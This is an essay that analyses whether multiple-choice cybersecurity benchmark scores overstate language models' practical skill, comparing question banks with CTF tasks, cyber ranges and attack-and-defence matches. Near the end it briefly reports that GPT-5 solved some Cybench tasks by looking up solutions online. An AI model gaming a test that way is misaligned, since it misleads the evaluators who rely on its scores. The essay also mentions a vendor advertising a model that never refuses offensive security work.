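# Why multiple-choice security scores overstate what language models can do in practice

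## What security question tests measure and what analysts do

Language models are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. Security companies have begun to build them into the tools that network defenders use, and anyone who wants to deploy one needs a way to tell how well it does the work. The easiest way is an exam in multiple-choice question answering (MCQA), where the model picks one or more of the listed options. Its question score is the share of items it answers correctly, and many models score 70 to 90 per cent on security exams of this kind. The claim at issue is that these scores overstate what a model can do in practice, when it has to search logs, sort alerts, respond to a break-in or solve a live exercise.

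*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized open model from Google, correctly answered 86.5 per cent of 500 multiple-choice questions about security. The model scored 36.1 per cent when it had to read descriptions of real software vulnerabilities and name the kind of weakness behind each one, with no options to pick from. Vulnerability analysts do this sort of labelling as part of their job, though it is still a small task, because all the evidence fits into a paragraph and nobody has to search for it. It is unclear whether the fifty-point gap proves that multiple-choice scores overstate what models can do in practice, because the two percentages are on different scales.

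### Who wrote the questions

MMLU Computer Security is the oldest of the common question banks and among the smallest. It has about 100 questions, all written by people, and is part of a 57-subject exam for language models from 2021. If a model's true accuracy is 85 per cent, random variation in which 100 questions are chosen can easily move its score by 7 points in either direction. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) left the bank out of their evaluation in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* because so few questions could give unreliable results.

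Language models wrote the question banks that followed. For SecEval (2023), the developers had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, write questions from passages in open textbooks, official documentation and industry standards. CyberMetric (2024) was made in much the same way, using the older GPT-3.5 and a search component that fetched passages from standards, research papers and books. Experts then spent more than 200 hours checking the result. CyberMetric comes in sets of 80, 500, 2,000 and 10,000 questions, and according to Kassianik and colleagues, the larger sets did not get the extra human check.

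Checking the questions matters because errors in them can lower scores. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert*, used GPT-4-Turbo to write the questions for their bank, CSEBenchmark, and then put 672 hours of human review into them. The reviewers found faults in 1,726 of 11,468 questions, or 15 per cent. The answer key was wrong in 384 cases, and no option was right in another 149, so before the corrections a candidate who knew everything would have lost nearly 5 percentage points.

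People supplied most of SecBench, which is far larger. Jing, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *SecBench*, extracted 10,551 questions from real exams and books, and then held a public contest for question writers that brought in some 34,000 more. Experienced practitioners graded the submissions. GPT-4 came in afterwards, to label each question by field and by whether it tests retained knowledge or logical reasoning, and it put 90.8 per cent of the multiple-choice items under retained knowledge. Even the reasoning label covers some fairly gentle material. In one such item, an organisation learns that the file-transfer service on a server has serious flaws and shuts the service down, and the candidate has to say whether this counts as risk reduction, avoidance, transfer or acceptance. (It is avoidance.)

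Professional exams are another source of human-written questions. For *CyberCertBench*, Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) collected 437 questions from websites where users share certification questions. They cover Cisco's networking exams, the product exams of the firewall maker Fortinet, industrial control systems, and ISA/IEC 62443, a standard for securing industrial plants. The researchers reviewed every answer key by hand. They also removed drag-and-drop items and items that depend on an image, and they concede that scenarios and practical configuration tasks are underrepresented, so the benchmark has little of the exam material closest to hands-on work.

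Two scoring details affect how to read these numbers. The chance baseline, the expected score from random guessing, is 25 per cent when a question has four options and one right answer. Some questions have several right answers, and for these both Keppler and colleagues and Jing and colleagues use exact-match scoring, which gives credit only if the model picks every correct option and no others. A model that finds two of three correct options therefore gets zero, the same as one that finds none.

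### Where the scores stop telling models apart

A test is saturated when most strong models score near the top, so that it no longer separates them. Keppler and colleagues ran 45 models, the newest from 2025, on their certification questions and on two older question banks. On the 80-question CyberMetric, 38 of the 45 scored above 90 per cent. The table lists six of them.

| Model | CyberMetric80 | MMLU Computer Security | Cisco exams | Fortinet products | ISA/IEC 62443 |
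|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95.0 | 80.0 | 67.0 | 51.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97.5 | 77.4 | 68.1 | 48.2 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100.0 | 84.0 | 80.6 | 53.9 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5 | 89.0 | 91.5 | 61.7 | 73.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97.5 | 91.0 | 89.5 | 62.4 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5 | 97.5 | 88.0 | 85.5 | 53.2 | 69.8 |

Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model that runs on a good desktop computer, ties with GPT-5 on CyberMetric80. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is years older, trails GPT-5 by two questions. People who have used these models don't consider them equally capable, and their scores in the Cisco column differ by 17 points or more.

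The Fortinet results are odder, because GPT-5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo are less than two points apart even though no model scored above 62.4 per cent and the test is nowhere near saturation. A hard test can fail to separate models too, if the difficulty comes from product details that few models were trained on. The hardest Fortinet items also tend to have several right answers, so exact-match scoring probably lowers all the Fortinet scores.

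Keppler and colleagues compare the models with a "human expert" line at 80 per cent, which the best models exceed on the Cisco questions. That line is the typical pass mark for such exams, and no human took this test. The researchers also built a harder version by removing every question that at least two of three small models, which can run on a laptop, could answer. This removed about half of the certification questions.

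Wang and colleagues designed CSEBenchmark to find out which parts of a security expert's knowledge language models lack. They broke that knowledge into 345 points and sorted these into facts to memorise, concepts to understand and procedures that take practice. A model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly five times in a row in each of four different orders of the options. GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models they tested, scored 94.9 per cent on facts and 81.8 per cent on procedures. Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest, scored 80.0 per cent on facts and 43.1 per cent on procedures.

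On 29 of the 345 points, no model reached 80 per cent, and 24 of those were procedures. Most concern specialised tools and uncommon commands: Wireshark, which records and dissects network traffic, the disk-forensics program Autopsy, the web-testing tool Burp Suite, and the catalogues of legitimate system programs that attackers abuse. The models did fine on everyday commands such as *ping* and *grep*. Wang and colleagues suspect that the rarer tools appear less often in the text that models learn from. All 12 models date from early 2025 or before, so the list has probably shrunk since. The gaps still matter because investigators use these tools.

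One result from the same work supports the use of question tests. When Wang and colleagues supplied the missing knowledge, the models corrected up to 84 per cent of their earlier mistakes on existing benchmarks for two security tasks. That figure is the best of several, but it suggests that a gap found with questions can cause failures elsewhere. Correct answers are weaker evidence that a model can do the work in practice, because picking the right Wireshark filter from four options is easier than deciding what to filter for in a recording of network traffic.

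### From the alert to the report

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems, examines alerts and responds to attacks. Suppose the team's monitoring software raises an alert that Microsoft Word, on a laptop in the accounts department, has started PowerShell, the Windows command tool, with an encoded command. Attackers do this, but badly made office add-ins occasionally do it too.

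The analyst has to choose what to look up, such as the decoded command, the e-mail that brought the document, the connections the laptop made in the next ten minutes, or whether other machines did the same thing that morning. To write a query for network connections, the analyst needs to know which of the company's log tables holds them, what its columns are called and which time zone it uses. A wrong column name does no harm because the query fails at once, but a query with the wrong time zone may return nothing. That result is hard to interpret because it can also mean that the laptop contacted no one, or that it stopped sending logs at 9:13.

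Suppose the query finds a connection to a web address that someone registered last week. That is suspicious, but a new supplier's website would look the same, so the analyst looks up something else, and may repeat this many times. Eventually the analyst has to weigh the evidence and decide whether to close the alert, pass it to a senior colleague, or cut the laptop off from the network. Cutting it off during the payroll run costs money, but leaving an attacker connected could cost far more. Finally, the analyst writes a report setting out what happened, in what order and with how much certainty, so that the next shift can act on it.

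Exam knowledge helps at every step. An analyst needs to know what PowerShell is, for example. But in an exam, the question writer has already picked out the relevant facts and included the right answer among the options. Weerawardhena and colleagues also found, after sorting the questions by topic, that common security benchmarks heavily overrepresent application security and underrepresent security operations, the SOC's own field.

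Task tests try to include the steps that question tests leave out. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, the solver must find a hidden string by exploiting or analysing a system, and a program can check the answer. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the solver carries out a multi-step attack or defence. In a log investigation, the model must write its own queries to search recorded events and work out what an intruder did. The model usually runs as an agent, which means it can repeatedly call tools, see the results and act again. The software that gives it tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold. A task score therefore measures the model and its scaffold together, and either may be the cause of a poor score.

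### Question scores as evidence of readiness

The gap between answering test questions and doing security work matters more because developers cite the scores in support of models they want people to use at work. Cisco's Foundation-Sec models are a well-documented case, partly because their developers are fairly open about the limits of the tests. The models are small, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and build on Meta's open Llama 3.1.

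In the first of the three reports, from April 2025, Kassianik and colleagues evaluate the base model on four security tests, three of them multiple-choice. They also describe pilots in SOCs, where the model summarises alerts, assembles timelines and drafts reports. They write that this shortens triage and lets analysts handle more alerts with higher accuracy, but they give no triage times or error rates. The closest they come to a measurement is an internal evaluation in which the model beat a general model of similar size by more than 10 per cent at extracting attack techniques from threat reports.

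Kassianik and colleagues also explain that they dropped SecEval because they consider it saturated, with Llama 3.1 8B scoring 86 per cent and GPT-4 scoring 90. Four months later, the Cisco evaluation included SecEval again. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept it too in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, citing a score of 84.8 as a sign of competitive performance. Six of their ten security tests are multiple-choice, and in the other four the model reads a text and then classifies, rates or extracts something. None of the ten requires the model to search a log or run a tool, though Yang and colleagues write that together they provide "comprehensive coverage of the knowledge and reasoning capabilities required for effective cybersecurity AI systems". The model scored only 41.1 per cent on one of the multiple-choice tests, an in-house set whose questions need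 several steps of inference, so the format alone doesn't guarantee a high score.

Weerawardhena and colleagues make the strongest claim about real work when they call CTIBench-VSP a "strong proxy" for performance on downstream analytics tasks. The claim applies only to this test, the severity-rating part of a set of tests on threat intelligence, and not to question banks in general. The model reads the description of a vulnerability and fills in eight ratings, such as whether the attacker needs physical access and whether a user has to do something first. A standard formula turns these into a severity between 0 and 10. Weerawardhena and colleagues argue that the task demands a nuanced understanding of technical language, but they do not compare its results with any downstream task.

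On this test, the security-trained model scores 0.802, slightly below the general Llama 3.1 8B at 0.815. Either the security training did nothing for analytic work, or the test is a weaker measure of analytic work than its label suggests. Judging from the numbers alone, the second seems more likely to me, because the same training raised the score on naming weaknesses from 55.8 to 69.2 per cent.

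### Three claims in one word

"Overstate" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about question scores often switch between them. It can be about level, meaning that the model gets a smaller share of real work right than its question score would suggest. It can be about ranking, meaning that the model with the higher question score is worse at the work. Or it can be about separation, meaning that two models have nearly the same question score but differ widely in practical skill. A manager who wants to let a model close alerts on its own needs to know about level, while a buyer choosing between two products only needs to know about ranking and separation.

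The results of Weerawardhena and colleagues include a small example of a ranking that flips between questions and practical tasks, and another of questions that fail to separate two models. Gemma 3 12B beats the Foundation-Sec model by 86.5 to 83.0 on the 500 CyberMetric questions but loses by 36.1 to 69.2 at naming weaknesses. DeepHat, another small security model, is almost level with Gemma on the questions at 86.9, but it names 66.4 per cent of the weaknesses correctly. These comparisons need some caution because naming weaknesses rewards familiarity with one particular catalogue. Gemma also has the best score of all 11 models at rating severity, so practical skill evidently varies by task, and rankings can flip between two practical tasks as well.

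Level is the hardest of the three to prove because percentages from two tests are not on a common scale, partly because guessing raises some scores more than others. If a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, the formula (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*) corrects its score *s* for the chance baseline *c*, which turns Gemma's 86.5 per cent into 82. Scores for naming weaknesses need almost no correction, since there are hundreds of possible labels. The score for severity rating is 1 minus a tenth of the average error, so a program that answered 5.0 for every vulnerability could never score below 0.5. A score of 0.5 is therefore modest on a four-option exam, respectable in naming weaknesses and worthless in severity rating.

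Scores corrected for guessing still depend on how difficult the questions are, which each test's makers decide. GPT-5 scores 97.5 per cent on CyberMetric80 but 53.2 per cent on the Fortinet questions, although the two tests use the same format and scoring rule. If it solved 70 per cent of the challenges in a live exercise, its CyberMetric80 score would overstate its practical skill and its Fortinet score would understate it.

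To make a convincing claim about a model's level of ability, researchers need a way to link the two tests. They can keep the content the same and change only the format, have working analysts take both tests, or decide in advance what the job requires and check whether the model meets that standard. To compare how the tests rank models, researchers only need to run the same models on both, because stretching or shrinking either scale doesn't change the models' order.

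## The same models on security questions and in live exercises

In October 2025 Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, published an unusually direct comparison of security knowledge and security practice. Its researchers tested language models on several question banks, then put some of the same models into live hacking exercises. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports about 70 per cent success on the knowledge questions, against 20 to 40 per cent in matches where agents attack and defend at the same time. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) repeated these figures in April 2026, in a paragraph that also describes scores on fixed CTF tests as close to the maximum.

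The 20 to 40 per cent figure is a poor measure of skill, but the results behind it contain better evidence. Two of the models, alias0 and alias1, are the company's own products, and so is CAI, the scaffold that ran most of the exercises.

### What the models had to do

For the knowledge part, the models answered the more than 2,000 questions in SecEval and the first 4,500 in the largest CyberMetric set. They also took two parts of CTIBench, a set of threat-intelligence tests. One, CTI-MCQ, is multiple-choice. The other, CTI-RCM, is the weakness-naming test that Gemma 3 12B did badly on. It offers no answer options, but Sanz-Gómez and colleagues count it as a knowledge test.

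The CTF part has an easy set, Base, with 23 challenges, and a harder set, Cybench, which many AI companies use to test their models. One Base challenge requires only *strings*, a standard command that prints the readable text inside a program file. Five models solved it, taking between 41 seconds and 11 minutes. Cybench covers cryptography, forensics, web security and the analysis of unknown programs. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues give its size as 38 tasks in one place and 35 in another, so one task is worth almost 3 percentage points either way. Each model got one attempt per challenge, apparently with a limit of 100 steps.

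The ten cyber ranges are exercises with a longer chain of steps. In a typical one, the model finds a WordPress site, guesses a password, opens a command line on the server and then gains administrator rights. Judging by the listed techniques, eight of the ten are break-ins like this, and only two lean towards forensics or traffic analysis. So even the practical half of CAIBench contains very little of a SOC analyst's daily work. Two of the ranges also appear in the list of Base challenges, so the ranges are not a fully separate test.

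In the attack-and-defence matches, two teams receive identical vulnerable machines. Each team has one agent that attacks the opponent's machine and one that repairs the team's own, and a match lasts 20 minutes. A team earns 100 points for a flag that an ordinary user of the opponent's machine can read and 200 for one that only the administrator can read. Each team's service is also checked once a minute, and the team earns 13 points if the service passes and loses 5 if it is down or faulty. A team that only keeps its service running therefore collects about 260 points, nearly as much as the 300 for taking over the opponent's machine completely.

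### Two points apart on CyberMetric, twenty-one on Cybench

Only four models have scores on both the question tests and the CTF tasks. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Type | alias1 | alias0 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric | multiple-choice | 89 | 88 | 87 | 88 |
| SecEval | multiple-choice | 72 | 78 | 70 | 71 |
| CTI-MCQ | multiple-choice | 73 | 75 | 73 | 67 |
| CTI-RCM | naming weaknesses, no options | 74 | 74 | 61 | 63 |
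| Base | easy CTF | 67 | 67 | 58 | 45 |
| Cybench | harder CTF | 31 | 14 | 28 | 10 |
| Cyber ranges | multi-step exercise | 50 | 30 | 60 | no score |

Judging by CyberMetric alone, a buyer would have no reason to pay for any of these models, because Qwen3-32B is free to download and scores within a point of the best. On Cybench, however, alias1 solved about three times as many tasks as Qwen3-32B. With 4,500 questions, even a two-point difference on CyberMetric is probably real, but it is far too small for a buyer to expect a threefold difference in solved tasks. Some of the missing 11 per cent may also be due to faulty questions, since the larger CyberMetric sets never got the extra human check.

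The small number of tasks calls for some caution. The gap between alias1 and Qwen3-32B on Cybench is about seven tasks, which is hard to attribute to luck. But alias1 leads GPT-5 there by only roughly one task, which means very little. Its nine-point lead over GPT-5 on Base also means little, because the published solving times list 15 solved challenges for alias1 and 14 for GPT-5.

The missing scores are a bigger problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the best scores on both CTF sets, 75 per cent on Base and 46 per cent on Cybench, but it has no question scores, and neither does Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-R1 has scores for all the question tests but none for the exercises. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also list a set of penetration tests, AutoPenBench, without giving any scores for it, and on the robot-hacking challenges they report a score only for alias1, which solved 6 of 27. With the missing scores,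 the study could have compared seven models, including the strongest one in the exercises.

### When the better exam candidate does worse

The company's own two models, alias0 and alias1, show the clearest reversal. On SecEval, alias0 beats alias1 by 78 to 72, a gap too large to be chance with over 2,000 questions. But alias0 loses by 14 to 31 on Cybench and by 30 to 50 on the cyber ranges. Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 show a weaker reversal. Qwen3-32B is one point ahead on both SecEval and CyberMetric, which is close to a tie, but GPT-5 solves nearly three times as many Cybench tasks.

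The SecEval scores look odd, though, because GPT-5 gets 70 per cent here, well below the 86 per cent that Kassianik and colleagues cite for the small Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5 is unlikely to know less about security than Llama 3.1 8B, so the two teams probably prompted the models or marked the answers differently. If Alias Robotics was strict about answer format, part of alias0's lead over alias1 could come from following the format more closely.

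A rank correlation measures how closely two tests agree on the order of the models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* models without ties, the formula is *ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks.

| Model | Rank on SecEval | Rank on Cybench | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
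| alias0 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| alias1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 10, so *ρ* = 1 − 60/60 = 0. Taken at face value, this result means that a model's SecEval rank does not help predict its Cybench rank.

With only four models, the correlation can't show whether question scores are useless for ranking models or quite good at it. If GPT-5 had solved two more Cybench tasks, it would have overtaken alias1, and the correlation would have dropped to −0.4. Ranking the models by their average on the three multiple-choice tests, instead of by SecEval alone, raises it to +0.4. Four models can come in only 24 different orders, of which 9 give a correlation of 0.4 or more and one gives perfect agreement, so even a high correlation could be luck. Alias0 and alias1 also come from the same company, so they may not be fully independent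 cases.

A later run gives some support to the reversal between alias0 and alias1. Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, tested 21 models on 33 Cybench tasks with three attempts each. Alias1 solved 42 per cent, GPT-5 33 and alias0 18, which is the same order as before. Alias1 therefore seems to be better at these tasks than alias0, but a buyer would not have seen it lead by more than a point on any of the three multiple-choice tests.

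### Twenty to forty per cent of what

The figures of "20 to 40 per cent success" in the attack-and-defence matches are win rates, so they depend on the opponent. Most readers would take them to mean that the models completed that share of the job.

The company's alias1 played only two opponents, GPT-5 and then Claude Sonnet 4, on the same ten machines. It won 2, tied 4 and lost 4 against GPT-5, so GPT-5's win rate was 40 per cent. It won 3, tied 5 and lost 2 against Claude Sonnet 4, whose win rate was therefore 20 per cent. The headline range of 20 to 40 per cent comes from these two win rates. alias1's own average was 25 per cent.

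When models play one another, each machine has at most one winner, so the average win rate of the two sides cannot exceed 50 per cent. If a share *t* of the games ends in a tie, the average falls to (1 − *t*)/2. Here 9 of 20 games were ties, which gives 27.5 per cent. Two teams of expert hackers or two teams of beginners would have the same average if they tied as often, so comparing this figure with a question score of 70 per cent does not show that the models are worse in practice than on questions.

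The scoring rules give little support for Sanz-Gómez and colleagues' view that the win rates are a sign of "a fundamental reasoning threshold" that current models cannot get past. A tie may mean that neither side could attack, or that both defended well. A team can also win without a successful attack, on uptime, if its opponent breaks its own service. This may explain why Claude Sonnet 4 beat alias1 on Securevault, a machine rated as hard, although Sanz-Gómez and colleagues write that it failed on everything above the easy level. They add that the timelines show few captured flags and many broken services. Those counts are much closer to evidence of weakness, and a table of them would have been a better main result.

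In *Cybersecurity AI*, a related study from the same company, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) staged 23 matches of 15 minutes each on the training platform Hack The Box, with Claude Sonnet 4 on both sides. Twelve ended in a draw, and only 3 of the other 11 were won by capturing flags. Of the 46 attacking agents, 28.3 per cent got into the opponent's machine. Among the defenders, 54.3 per cent fixed at least one vulnerability, but only 23.9 per cent did so while keeping the service fully available, and 15.2 per cent also kept the intruder out for the whole match.

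These rates support the idea that the agents were struggling, because they would rise if the agents got better at the job. The 54.3 and 23.9 per cent also illustrate the difference between knowing a fix and applying it to a machine in use. But 15 minutes is not long for a break-in or a repair, and the rates can't be compared with a question score because CAIBench doesn't have one for Claude Sonnet 4.

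### How much the scaffold changed

CAIBench also claims that the right match of model and scaffold makes up to a 2.6-fold difference in attack-and-defence matches. This comes from a separate round on only two machines, both rated very easy. CAI with alias1 competed against Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, each with its own model. According to *Benchmarking*, a page on Alias Robotics' website, CAI scored 751 points, and the next best, Claude Code and Codex, scored 286 each.

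The comparison favours CAI, because its 751 points are its best scores from four matches, while each rival played only one. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also give each product's share of the points in its match. Claude Code's was 42.6 per cent, which leaves 57.4 per cent for CAI, or 1.35 times as many points. The results table lists CAI as winning 30 per cent of its games in this round, but it must have won at least half, because Gemini CLI and Qwen Code lost on every machine.

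Even a correct number would not isolate the scaffold's effect, because the model changed along with the scaffold in every match. Measuring that effect requires running the same model in two scaffolds, and no model in this round was run that way. Alias Robotics nevertheless presents CAIBench on its news page as showing that agent architecture matters more than model size.

The company's later work gets somewhat closer. Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues report that success rose from 20.0 to 42.9 per cent across 44 cyber-range tests when they added a planning component based on game theory to the agent. If everything else stayed the same, that component more than doubled the success rate, though 44 tests are few. They also compare three approaches on the Base challenges, with success rates of 47.8, 82.6 and 100 per cent, but a person had to carry out the commands in the weakest approach,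 so the approaches differed in more than their software.

Scores also depend on the time and money allowed for each task. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) ran Cybench once with 40 minutes and 10 dollars per task and once with 240 minutes and 40 dollars, and report that alias1's competitors did markedly worse on the smaller budget. They complain, with some justification, that the big AI companies publish CTF scores without stating the scaffold, the time limit or the cost. Such details can change a score considerably. In the 2026 rerun by Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73 per cent of Cybench with three attempts per task, whereas Anthropic, its developer, had reported 93 per cent with one.

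In the table of four models, GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B ran in a scaffold that Alias Robotics built and could have tuned to alias1. Their task scores are therefore best read as a lower limit on what they could do in October 2025. Question scores depend much less on the scaffold, which is one reason people like them.

### What this means for "overstate"

The study gives little support to the claim that multiple-choice scores overstate a model's level of practical skill. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues cite alias1, which scored 89 per cent on CyberMetric and 31 on Cybench, a gap of 58 points. But the size of the gap depends on which tests are compared. The same model scored 72 on SecEval and 67 on Base, a gap of 5, while the gap between CyberMetric and the robot challenges was 67. GPT-5 scored 61 per cent at naming weaknesses and 60 on the cyber ranges, which doesn't show that its knowledge and practical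 skill are equal. No human analysts took both kinds of test, so there is no baseline for judging any of these gaps.

Task scores can also be too high or too low. The US standards agency NIST found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench task by looking up the solution online. If GPT-5 could do the same in CAIBench, three such cases would make up about a third of the tasks it solved there. Scores can be too low because a model that refuses to attack a system gets the same zero as one that doesn't know how. Alias Robotics mentions high refusal rates on exploitation challenges for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 in its documentation page *Jeopardy-style CTF Benchmarks*, and advertises alias1 as a model that never refuses. Outsiders would have trouble checking how much this affects the scores. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues write that all scripts and data are public, but according to the same documentation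 page, only paying subscribers can run the CTF part of CAIBench.

The only believable reversal in ranking is between alias0 and alias1, and two more solved tasks would have changed the correlation. This is enough to show that a model can score higher than another on security questions and do worse in live exercises, but not how often this happens.

The study is most convincing in showing that practical tests can separate models with similar multiple-choice scores. Four models are within two points of each other on CyberMetric but differ threefold on Cybench, and the three of them that tried the cyber ranges scored between 30 and 60 per cent. Neither the company's interest in the outcome nor the imperfect scaffold easily explains these differences, since alias0 and alias1 have the same maker and are still one point apart on CyberMetric and 17 apart on Cybench. A practical test also has to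 be hard enough to separate models, since alias0 and alias1 both scored 67 per cent on the Base challenges, which distinguished them no better than CyberMetric did.

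## The same knowledge tested with and without answer options

CAIBench's questions and exercises cover different material, so the answer options may explain little of the gap between their scores. A better test is to ask the same question with and without options. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, did this with 1,996 questions about CTF techniques. They also measured how often models solved whole challenges.

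### Two versions of every question

People who solve a CTF challenge often publish a write-up explaining how. Ji and colleagues collected more than 10,000 write-ups from over 700 competitions and kept 1,084, each with at least 30 lines of text, a description of the challenge, and no images or links. GPT-4 then extracted up to two knowledge points from each write-up. A knowledge point consists of a scenario, an attack method that works in it, and usually an example command or input that carries out the attack.

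DeepSeek, a model from another developer, rated how well each of 2,078 knowledge points matched its write-up on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers kept the 2,013 that scored 5. GPT-4 wrote a single-choice question with four options for each, and 1,996 questions remained after DeepSeek checked the answers. These form the single-choice half of the CTFKnow benchmark. For the open half, the researchers deleted the options and changed "which of the following" to "what". Two researchers also checked 323 items by hand and found slight errors in two, so the answer key is probably wrong in fewer than 3 per cent of cases.

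In one question, a server runs an attacker's commands but reveals only whether each one succeeded or failed. The candidate has to find a command that shows whether the current folder contains files starting with a certain letter. The right option counts the matching files and then checks the count. One of the wrong options lists the folder and ignores the letter, so a candidate can rule it out without knowing the trick. In the open version, the candidate has to write the command.

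The reference command in this example is also flawed. It succeeds only if the count contains the digit 1, so it would fail if there were two matching files. A simpler command that works for any number of files would be better, but another model marks the open answers and could reject it, because its instructions require "exactly the same effect as the reference answer". The flaw matters little in the multiple-choice version because the other three options are worse.

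### Guessing explains only a few points

All five models scored much lower without answer options. GPT-4o's score fell from 87.83 to 50.70 per cent, and that of Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, fell from 86.52 to 36.82. Five students who play in CTF competitions answered a sample of the questions, and their scores fell too. The table shows percentages, except in the last column, which is in percentage points.

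| Who answered | With options | With options, corrected for guessing | Without options | Fall left after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.83 | 83.8 | 50.70 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 86.52 | 82.0 | 36.82 | 45.2 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.87 | 81.2 | 51.90 | 29.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 79.21 | 72.3 | 35.37 | 36.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 79.16 | 72.2 | 30.36 | 41.9 |
| Five students | 63.33 | 51.1 | 32.66 | 18.4 |

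The third column uses the formula applied earlier to Gemma's CyberMetric score. The formula assumes that a model guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know the answer. For GPT-4o it gives (0.8783 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 83.8 per cent. The correction lowers the models' scores by 4 to 7 points, while removing the answer options lowers them by 34 to 50 points.

GPT-4o could probably do better than guess blindly, because the instructions given to GPT-4 for writing the questions asked for wrong options with "very obvious mistakes". If GPT-4o could always rule out two options and guessed between the other two when it didn't know the answer, its corrected score would be 75.7 per cent, still 25 points above its open score.

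The formula also works in reverse. If GPT-4o knew only the answers it could produce in the open version, it must have picked the right option on 75 per cent of the other questions. The figure is 79 per cent for Llama-3-70B and 46 per cent for the students. Blind guessing among four options would be right about 25 per cent of the time, so the models must recognise many answers that they can't produce to the grader's satisfaction. Some of this recognition may need little security knowledge, since the wording of the options can give the answer away.

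A model's ability to recognise the right answer helps an analyst only if someone or something proposes that answer first. This could happen, for example, when a colleague suggests three explanations for an alert and asks the model which fits best.

### A tie with options, fifteen points apart without

With answer options, Llama-3-70B gets 13 more of the 1,996 questions right than GPT-4-Turbo, which is effectively a tie. Without options, GPT-4-Turbo gets 301 more right than Llama-3-70B, a lead of 15 percentage points.

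The models' ranking changes less than this suggests. The rank correlation between the two versions is 0.7, and GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mixtral-8x7B are fourth and fifth in both. But the gap between the best and worst models grows from 9 points with answer options to 22 without. The four models in CAIBench showed a similar pattern, scoring about the same on CyberMetric and far apart on Cybench, but those two benchmarks differ in subject matter as well as format.

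Part of Llama-3-70B's 15-point deficit may come from the grader, which was GPT-4-Turbo itself. Ji and colleagues had a second model, Qwen2.5-72B, re-mark GPT-4-Turbo's open answers. It gave them 55.26 per cent, slightly more than the 51.90 per cent from GPT-4-Turbo's own marking. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4-Turbo overscored its own answers, but it does not establish that the grading is free of bias, as Ji and colleagues conclude. They report no second marking for Llama-3-70B, so GPT-4-Turbo may still have scored Llama-3-70B's answers too low.

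### The students fell too

The strict marking probably accounts for some of the fall. An answer with the right method and one mistake in the command gets no credit, whereas the single-choice version includes the correct command among its options. The two versions therefore differ in the standard of correctness as well as in format, which makes CTFKnow an imperfect experiment. Ji and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected answers were nearly right.

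Each of the five students had 120 minutes for 90 single-choice and 30 open questions, about a minute per question. People marked the students' open answers because a model might have misjudged such brief responses. After the correction for guessing, the students kept 64 per cent of their score without the answer options. GPT-4-Turbo also kept 64 per cent, GPT-4o kept 61 and Llama-3-70B only 45. Five students under time pressure are a weak basis for comparison, but the drop is evidently not unique to language models. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o also clearly beat the students in both versions, so their scores of about 50 per cent are not bad by the standard of student competitors.

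Ji and colleagues also compared scores on the open questions with the difficulty of the original challenges, measured by the points each was worth in its competition. GPT-4o correctly answered nearly 80 per cent of the open questions from the easiest challenges and about 45 per cent from the hardest. This supports using the open questions as a test, since they seem to get harder for some of the same reasons as the challenges. However, all five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may be able to produce more of the answers they can pick from a list.

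### From the right answer to a solved challenge

Even a correct open answer doesn't solve a challenge. The solver has to open the files, notice the weakness without a question pointing to it, write the attack, run it and fix it when it fails. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 87.83 per cent on the single-choice questions but solved only 19.5 per cent of actual CTF tasks, or 36.5 per cent when it could retrieve relevant knowledge.

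Both solve rates appear to be mistakes. Ji and colleagues, whose work the survey summarises, instead report 39 of 100 challenges solved on InterCode-CTF, a set taken from the picoCTF competition, and 73 of 100 with an improved agent. Dividing 39 and 73 by 200 gives exactly 19.5 and 36.5 per cent, and He and colleagues list InterCode as having more than 200 tasks, so they probably used the wrong total. The model was also GPT-4-Turbo, not GPT-4o, and the improved agent had better tools as well as retrieval.

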